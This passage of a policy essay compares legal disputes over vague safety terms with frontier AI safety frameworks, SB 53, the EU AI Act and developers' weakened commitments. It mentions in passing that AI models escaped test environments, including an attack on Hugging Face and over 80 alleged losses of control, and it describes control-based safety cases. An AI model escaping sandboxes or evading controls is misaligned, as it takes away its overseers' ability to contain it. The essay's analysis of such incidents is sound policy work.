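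Justice William Rehnquist would have gone further and struck down part of the statute. He thought Congress had given OSHA no guidance on where to set the limit when no safe level was known, leaving the agency a choice that legislators should make themselves.

### "Adequate protection" from nuclear accidents

Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure that nuclear plants provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The main dispute in court was whether the NRC could accept inadequate protection merely because more would be expensive.

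Engineers keep finding ways to make reactors safer, and the NRC has to decide when to order changes to plants it has already licensed. The first rule on this dates from 1970. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission said the rule had let the NRC neglect older plants, while other officials complained that needless changes had cost consumers billions of dollars. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule to order a change only if the extra safety justified the cost. It made an exception for changes needed for adequate protection, but said it would still weigh costs when it revised its view of what adequate protection required.

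A campaign group challenged the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1987). Under the ruling, the NRC must order whatever is necessary for adequate protection, regardless of cost. It may also order improvements beyond that level, but can decline to if they cost too much. If a plant needs a $50 million cooling system to be adequately safe, the operator has to install it or shut the plant, but if the plant is already adequately safe, the NRC can decide that the same system isn't worth the money.

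The court threw out the rule, and the NRC rewrote it to exclude cost from the first tier. The campaigners sued again. They pointed out that the NRC could still take cost into account by putting an expensive measure in the second tier, and they wanted "objective criteria" for telling the tiers apart. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule without requiring any. The campaigners had a point, but the court preferred to wait for a case in which the NRC had misused the rule.

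*Adequate protection at the DOE's nuclear facilities* (Jamali, 2015) points out that neither Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nor any court has defined "adequate protection", and the NRC decides case by case. In 2009, two states and several groups complained that the NRC's security rules didn't require plants to defend against air attacks. Courthouse News reported that a federal appeals court upheld the rules because adequate protection is not "absolute protection".

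The NRC has been able to keep the phrase while changing the detailed rules under it. Its older licensing rules were written for water-cooled reactors, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions. In March 2026 it completed licensing rules for those designs. According to the NRC, they were the first new rules on initial licensing since 1989.

"Adequate" also appears in the AI laws. The EU requires an adequate level of cybersecurity, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they review the adequacy of their safeguards. Developers can't assume the word lets them weigh cost. But the D.C. Circuit relied heavily on the history of nuclear legislation, so the ruling is only an example of how a court might reason. The end of *Chevron* deference doesn't affect the ruling, because the judges interpreted the statute for themselves.

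### An asbestos ban and the price of a life

The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, and its experts reviewed more than a hundred studies. The Toxic Substances Control Act let the agency act against an "unreasonable risk" to health, using the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection. In 1989 the EPA banned most asbestos products in three stages.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The EPA had compared having no new rules with having almost no new asbestos, and had never calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. The judges held that the agency should have started with the mildest option and worked up, estimating the costs and benefits of each.

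The judges then went through the products one at a time. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives over 13 years, at $43 million to $76 million each. Banning shingles would have cost $72 million to $106 million per life saved. The judges said it wasn't their job to decide how much to spend on saving a life, but they clearly thought these sums were too high. By the EPA's estimates, the ban as a whole would have cost much less per life, roughly $2 million to $5 million. The agency expected it to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method, for $450 million to $800 million.

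Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, and the judges were "tempted to uphold" that part of the asbestos ban. They didn't, partly because the EPA had not studied whether older cars would crash more often with asbestos-free replacement brakes. A regulator that took an AI model off the market could face the same objection if users moved to one with weaker safeguards.

Only a ban on new uses of asbestos survived, according to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. The agency never again tried to ban a chemical under the old law, and Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered that law a "dead letter". In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The EPA banned chrysotile, the only asbestos still imported, in March 2024, and opponents challenged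 that ban in the Fifth Circuit too. ACSH's *Asbestos Tug of War* gives the history from a pro-industry point of view.

Nobody in the case doubted that asbestos kills people, but the EPA lost because it failed to prove that milder regulation would be inadequate. If an AI regulator had to meet that standard before stopping a release, it would need good estimates of how well each lesser safeguard works, and it would have far less evidence than the EPA had.

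### Can a permit demand a result without saying how?

San Francisco's Oceanside treatment plant handles sewage and rainwater together and overflows into the Pacific during heavy storms. The plant's permit forbade discharges that "cause or contribute to" a violation of water quality standards. The city complained that it could follow every specific instruction in its permit and still face penalties because the sea was too dirty.

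In *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court agreed with the city by five votes to four. The Court wrote that "end-result" terms "do not spell out what a permittee must do or refrain from doing" (quoted in Dickinson Wright's *Supreme Court Limits EPA's Power Over NPDES Water Permits*). The EPA can limit what comes out of the pipe or require particular practices, but it must work out which limits or practices will keep the water clean. The Court reasoned partly that when several plants discharge into the same bay, it is hard to tell whose sewage broke the standard.

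In *US Supreme Court Limits EPA Clean Water Act Permitting Authority* (2025), the law firm Jones Day expects the decision to give companies fairer notice of their duties. It also expects delays, because the EPA and the states must now write more specific permits and about a third of renewals were already late.

The decision interprets the Clean Water Act and doesn't stop legislators from making companies answerable for results, which negligence law has always done. But the decision shows what might have happened to the ban on unreasonably risky models that New York removed from the RAISE Act. The ban was an end-result requirement, and developers would have complained about it much as San Francisco did.

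OpenAI's promise to keep remaining risks at "acceptable" levels is a similar term. It is hard to see what a regulator could replace it with, because although engineers know how to build a bigger storm tank, no one can yet tell a developer which steps will reliably keep a model under control.

### How far do these cases carry over to AI?

| Wording | Who settled its meaning | How long it took | What happened to the rule |
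|---|---|---|---|
| "Reasonably practicable" (mines) | A court set the test; regulators and later courts apply it | 38 years from the act to *Edwards* | Still in use |
| "Safe" employment (benzene) | The Supreme Court required a significant risk; OSHA chose the figure | 2 years from the limit to the ruling, 9 to a limit that lasted | Struck down, then adopted again with better evidence |
| "Adequate protection" (nuclear) | A court excluded cost; the NRC decides the level | 4 years for the question of cost; still no general definition | Struck down, rewritten and upheld |
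| "Unreasonable risk" (asbestos) | An appeals court, until Congress changed the test | 12 years from the EPA's first notice to the ruling, 45 to a new ban | Mostly struck down |
| "Cause or contribute to" (sewage) | The Supreme Court | About 5 years from the permit to the ruling | The EPA can no longer use such terms |

Even the fastest of these disputes lasted longer than most AI models stay in use. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within three months of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A developer will usually have replaced a model by the time a court rules on whether it was safe enough. A ruling on whether cost counts, or on who has the burden of proof, would still be useful, just as Asquith's test is useful to industries that didn't exist in 1949.

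The shortage of accident data is a bigger obstacle. In the *Benzene* case, OSHA could cite a study that found seven more leukaemia deaths than expected among about 600 workers over 25 years. No AI model has caused a disaster large enough to count as catastrophic under the state laws, so there is no comparable data.

Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $10 million and remove the risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people. At $10 million per life, the accident would do $10 billion of harm. If its probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 million, the same as the cost of testing, and under Asquith's test the developer must do the testing. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $100,000. The testing then costs 100 times what it is worth, and the developer can refuse. Experts on AI risk can easily disagree by a factor of 100, and a judge has no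 good way to choose between them.

When the evidence is inconclusive like this, the party with the burden of proof loses. The National Coal Board lost because it couldn't show that the risk was small enough, and OSHA lost because it hadn't shown that the risk was large enough. In a suit under SB 53, the attorney general would ordinarily have to prove that a risk was foreseeable and material, which favours the developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that doesn't follow the code of practice has to show that its own measures are adequate, which is closer to the Coal Board's position in *Edwards*.

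Near-misses can make up for some of the missing data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a common belief among safety engineers that people can often foresee and avoid catastrophic accidents if they pay enough attention to process and learn from near-misses. The attack on Hugging Face was a near-miss. It reveals little about the odds of a catastrophe, but no large developer could plausibly claim afterward that an escape from a test environment was unforeseeable. But this evidence accumulates only if companies report such events, and California's Office of Emergency Services decided that this one fell below the reporting threshold.

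### Would safety cases help?

Several researchers want AI developers to adopt safety cases, which British regulators use offshore. In *Safety Cases* (2025), Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that writing and reviewing safety cases would help developers keep many of their existing promises. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that frontier AI fits an ordinary definition of a safety-critical system in some uses, because its failure could kill people or seriously damage property. It adds that in established industries a safety case covers a system's whole life and includes an assessment of how confident its authors are. A safety case that a developer revises with every update would suit AI better than one written once for a release.

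Some of these arguments are already fairly specific. Korbak and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent working inside the company that built it. The developer claims that its controls would stop the agent even if the agent tried to get round them, without claiming that the agent is trustworthy. It supports this with tests in which a team of people tries hard to make the agent succeed. A reviewer of such a document for OpenAI's July tests could usefully have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed.

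Sceptics doubt that anyone can yet make a strong enough safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case built on the claim that a model is too weak to help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to justify any figure, although trying to produce one improved the argument. That claim was one of the easier ones to test, because it is about what a model can't do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in January 2025 that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance, and unlikely to stop work until they can.

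A safety case can also be flawed without anyone noticing. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had finished its safety case less than two years earlier. The official review found the safety case full of errors and blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. AI developers have a commercial reason to make the same assumption about a model that resembles the last one.

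The sceptics are probably right that no safety case can currently give a court a reliable probability of disaster. A safety case could still help a judge by recording what the developer believed, what evidence it had and what it assumed before the outcome was known. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a written argument that the model lacked autonomy would have given a court something to examine besides OpenAI's later account of what it had meant.

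In the offshore industry, safety cases depend on a regulator that understands the argument and can reject it. No official in California, New York or Illinois can reject a safety case for an AI model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent auditors review companies' safety cases along with the raw test results. Few organisations are qualified to do this now, but the paper cites the growth of product-testing laboratories as evidence that enough demand can eventually create them.

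## How does unclear law change what companies do?

A company that can't predict how a court will read a safety rule may take more care than the court would require, or it may take none. It may also spend its money on committees and documents that look like compliance. AI developers have weakened many of the promises in their frameworks, but they began doing so before any state could enforce them.

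### Too much care or too little

Craswell and Calfee's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) models how a company behaves when it doesn't know exactly where a court will set the standard. Uncertainty can lead the company to do more or less than the law requires, even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. A version of the paper was published in 1986 as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

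Unclear law gives companies two opposing incentives. A careless company may escape punishment because the court happens to be lenient, so companies have less reason to be careful. But extra care also lowers the chance of falling short of the court's standard, which gives a company reason to do more than it expects the court to require.

Suppose care costs 1 per unit, and a company that takes less care than the court requires pays a fixed penalty of 10. If the company is certain that the court will require 6 units, it takes exactly 6, because 6 units cost less than the penalty and a seventh would gain it nothing.

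Now suppose the court's standard follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 6. The standard deviation measures how uncertain it is, and about two-thirds of the time the standard will be within one standard deviation of 6. The company chooses the amount of care that minimises its expected cost:

expected cost = care + 10 × (chance that the court requires more care)

| Standard deviation | Care the company takes | Chance of the penalty | Expected cost | Expected cost of taking no care |
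|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0% | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 5% | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 12% | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 98% | 9.8 | 9.8 |

With a standard deviation of 1, a company that stops at 6 units of care has a 50% chance of paying the penalty. A seventh unit cuts that chance to 16%, which saves 3.4 on average and costs 1. The company keeps adding care until a little more would save less than it costs, at about 7.7 units. With a standard deviation of 2, it needs a wider safety margin and stops at about 8.4.

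With a standard deviation of 3, that margin becomes too expensive. If the company takes care, its best choice is about 8.3 units, which still leaves a 23% chance of the penalty and an expected cost of 10.5. Taking no care costs 9.8, so the company takes none. The level of care drops abruptly, from more than 8 units to none, when the standard deviation reaches about 2.4.

When the law is vague, companies tend to be too cautious if the penalty is heavy and may take no care at all if it is light. If the penalty were 20 instead of 10, the same company facing the same very uncertain standard would take about 10 units of care, far more than the court probably wants.

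The effect of unclear law also depends on how the penalty is calculated. Craswell and Calfee found that uncertainty always leads to too little care if a company pays only for the extra harm it caused by falling short. A company that just misses the standard then pays almost nothing, so it has no reason to leave a margin of safety.

### Clear rules and their costs

A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by writing more precise rules. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between rules and standards as a choice about when to decide what the law requires. With a rule, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour, lawmakers decide before anyone drives. If they instead ban driving at an "excessive speed", which is a standard, a court decides afterwards what speed was excessive.

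A good rule costs more to write than a standard because lawmakers have to study the subject first. But everyone who must follow a standard pays to predict what it means, and courts pay to apply it. Rules are therefore a better investment when the same situation comes up often. If an agency spent $6 million working out exactly when a developer must report an escaped model, and the rule saved $50,000 in legal and technical work per incident, it would pay for itself after 120 incidents. That many incidents is plausible, since California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI alone acknowledged more than 80 losses of control.

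Rules also cover some harmless conduct, miss some dangerous conduct, and go out of date, as a compute threshold does. Under Kaplow's argument, legislators have a respectable reason to leave some terms open, because there are so few large developers and the technology changes so fast.

Companies often prefer a clear rule to a vague one, even if the clear rule is less favourable. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that this is why large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and accept less favourable rules in return. In the worked example, an unclear requirement that averages 6 units with a standard deviation of 1 gives the company an expected cost of 8.1, so it would rather have a clear requirement of 8 units. OpenAI's request for a stricter but clearer SB 53 fits this pattern, although OpenAI may have had other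 motives.

### Structures that look like compliance

In Craswell and Calfee's model, the company chooses how much care to take but has no influence on the standard the court sets. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that companies also influence the standard. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers responded by creating grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Nobody knew whether these satisfied the law, but they showed that the employer was paying attention to it. Managers and lawyers came to see them as what the law required, and eventually many judges did too.

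Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested this theory in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal rulings in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They counted a ruling as deferential only if the judge inferred from the mere presence of an employer's procedures that the employer had not discriminated. Mentioning the procedures or treating them as relevant was not enough. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the judge had to rule on features of an organisation that nobody could observe directly.

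Krieger, Best and Edelman returned to the same data in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015) and found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on such structures uncritically. Some of those employers may have had stronger cases anyway, and the sample leaves out disputes that settled without a ruling. But judges who don't examine a procedure can't tell whether it works. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarises Edelman's later argument that many of these practices "do little to change discrimination on the ground".

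AI safety meets one of the two conditions that made judges likely to defer to companies' compliance structures. A judge can't see whether a model is dangerous, but can easily see that its developer has a safety committee and a published framework. The other condition, a plaintiff with few resources, is mostly missing under SB 53, because the attorney general would bring the case and has the resources to question whether the committee does anything.

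In Craswell and Calfee's model, a 50% chance that the law doesn't cover some conduct has the same effect as a 50% chance of not being caught. Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman tested this in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (2009) by giving students versions of a scenario with the same expected penalty. Students were less inclined to comply when the uncertainty came from the law's wording than when it came from weak enforcement, because an unclear law lets people tell themselves that they aren't breaking it.

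People also avoid information that would make their duty clear. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About 74% chose the equal split. The researchers hid the stranger's payoff from a second group, who could reveal it for free. About 44% didn't look, and among those whose hidden payoffs matched the original choice, only 38% picked the equal split. The groups were small, and the participants were students dividing a few dollars, not companies. Still, the result fits Arnold and Llerena's warning that a duty triggered by a risk assessment discourages thorough assessment.

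### Do AI developers keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. It divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

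The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Some of the companies also barely developed models. Wang and colleagues blamed the promises, which were often too vague to establish what would count as keeping them.

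In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI assessed what companies promise rather than what they do. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies leaving out provisions that others have already adopted.

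In SaferAI's ratings, no company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. SaferAI chose the criteria and their weights, and low scores are unsurprising in such a young field. A company with a weak framework might also do more in private than it promises, but only the promises in its framework are enforceable under SB 53.

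Some of the highest scores were for visible structures of the kind Edelman described. OpenAI got 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, although the company's leaders can make decisions without it. Anthropic got 75% for external audit because it promised a yearly outside review, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A judge who accepted either structure as proof of safety would make the mistake Edelman found in employment cases.

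Neither study measures compliance with SB 53. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence a year before the law took effect, and Stelling and colleagues scored only documents.

### Have frameworks become weaker since they became enforceable?

Several developers have replaced firm or measurable promises with looser ones. The examples below come from the texts that *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares.

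| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025: pause training if a model needs stronger security, until that security is in place | February 2026: delay as needed, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025: a threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | September 2025: "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
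| Meta | February 2025: do not release a high-risk model, and reduce the risk to moderate | April 2026: release the model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| xAI | December 2025: a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK | June 2026: risk acceptance criteria with no figure |

Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies, promise by promise. Of the 306 promises that changed materially, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. If the 173 new promises, which this figure leaves out, all count as improvements, slightly under half of the changes weakened the frameworks. The 75% also includes changes that strengthened a promise in some ways and weakened it in others, but excluding them only lowers it to 70%. Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently.

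The timing doesn't suggest that SB 53 caused the weakening. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing promises in versions published before 1 January 2026, when the act took effect, and 72% in later ones. OpenAI weakened or removed 30 promises and strengthened two in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the act. DeepMind removed its "2x" a week before the signing, and in its next revision, in April 2026, it strengthened ten promises and weakened six.

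These dates don't rule out the law as a cause either, because companies knew that regulation was coming and the EU had passed its AI Act in 2024. Competition, commercial pressure and experience with the older promises could all have had the same effect, and 12 pairs of documents are too few to distinguish between these possible causes.

Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how its framework should improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and in its change log it gave the purpose as "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's code requires a review at least once a year, so in this case a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise.

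Frameworks also increasingly depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. DeepMind's September 2025 version lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards under such a clause, it also lowers the baseline for the others. But a company that keeps a costly safeguard after everyone else has dropped it may lose customers without making the world much safer.

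According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers also broadened their frameworks in 2025, adding sections on harmful manipulation, misaligned models and models that copy themselves. A framework can therefore cover more risks while promising less about each.

### Can outsiders see what has changed?

Zhu found that when companies published an account of their changes, 64% of the material changes could not be clearly identified from it. For about half of those, the account mentioned the general subject but not the specific change or its direction. Weakenings were harder to spot than strengthenings: 70% could not be clearly identified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

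SB 53 doesn't solve this, because it requires companies to justify a material change, not to list what changed. A company can truthfully explain its general reasons and still leave readers to work out which promises it dropped. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the promise. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, in February 2026.

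The documents that matter most under SB 53 can be even harder to compare. Anthropic published four versions of its separate compliance framework between December 2025 and July 2026, and changed some risk thresholds in each of the later three. When Zhu collected the documents, the first three were no longer on the site that had hosted them. To check whether Anthropic followed the rules that applied to a model it released in April, a reader would need the March version. The attorney general could demand a copy, but the public can read only the company's short description of the changes.

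### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic's February 2026 revision was the most controversial. In its first policy, in 2023, the company promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the general promise in version 3.0. KQED reported that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in its safety index.

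Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement. First, its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, it might be unable to meet its strictest security requirements alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, the level of security that would protect against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

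Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. None of the three reasons concerns legal liability, and Anthropic calls the policy voluntary. Its lawyers may still have worried that a court would enforce the promise, but the announcement provides no evidence of that.

Williams and Freund, of the think tank GovAI, report another of the company's arguments in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. The new policy instead requires regular reports on overall risk, which also cover some models that only the company's staff can use. Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better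 to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. An escape clause had also made the old promise conditional on competitors' behaviour.

They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed governments in a way another report will not, and the company still largely judges its own progress. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the company has basically given up hard barriers to releasing a model and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

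When a pause depends on a threshold nobody can measure, people are tempted to read the evidence in whatever way suits them. But removing the pause doesn't make the threshold any easier to measure, and it leaves a court or the public with less to hold the company to.

### Is a million-dollar penalty enough?

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, or about 18 hours' worth, for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million every 90 seconds.

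A $1 million fine alone gives a developer little financial reason to take care. If another month of testing would cost the developer $50 million in delayed sales, the fine wouldn't change its decision, even if the law were clear and the fine were guaranteed. The state would have to prove more than 50 violations before testing became cheaper.

Craswell and Calfee also calculated that a fixed fine should equal the harm that a little more care would prevent, divided by how much that care would lower the chance of being fined. If extra testing would prevent $10 million of expected harm and lower the chance of a fine by five percentage points, the fine should be $10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million.

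Developers who take SB 53 seriously must therefore have other reasons. Reputation is an obvious one, but investors and customers punish a company that cheats them more than one that harms strangers. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues, found that 585 American companies accused of misstating their accounts lost more than seven times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties. But in a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff and other colleagues found that companies lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, so reputation added little.

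Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, but business customers might still leave if they feared that its models would attack their own systems. A broken promise damages a company's reputation only if people notice it, which is difficult if the company reports its changes selectively or makes promises that nobody can test.

An injunction under the Unfair Competition Law could cost a developer far more than SB 53's fine. A judge could order the developer to delay a model's release until it finishes the tests it promised. If the model would earn $5 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost $150 million. A judge would probably want a specific promise to enforce, though, so this threat is strongest against developers with the clearest frameworks.

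Investor suits can be expensive too. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to shareholders who accused it of hiding a security flaw in its social network, Google+, which is 350 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A developer whose shares fell after a safety failure could face a similar claim if it had told investors that it followed its framework. The shareholders would have to prove that the statement was materially false, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that the truth coming out caused their losses.

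Vague wording would also help the company against investor suits. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed an investor suit because the insurer's statements about its commitment to compliance were too generic for investors to rely on. Investor suits and injunctions probably deter a large listed developer more than SB 53's penalty does, but a developer can reduce its exposure to both by promising less.
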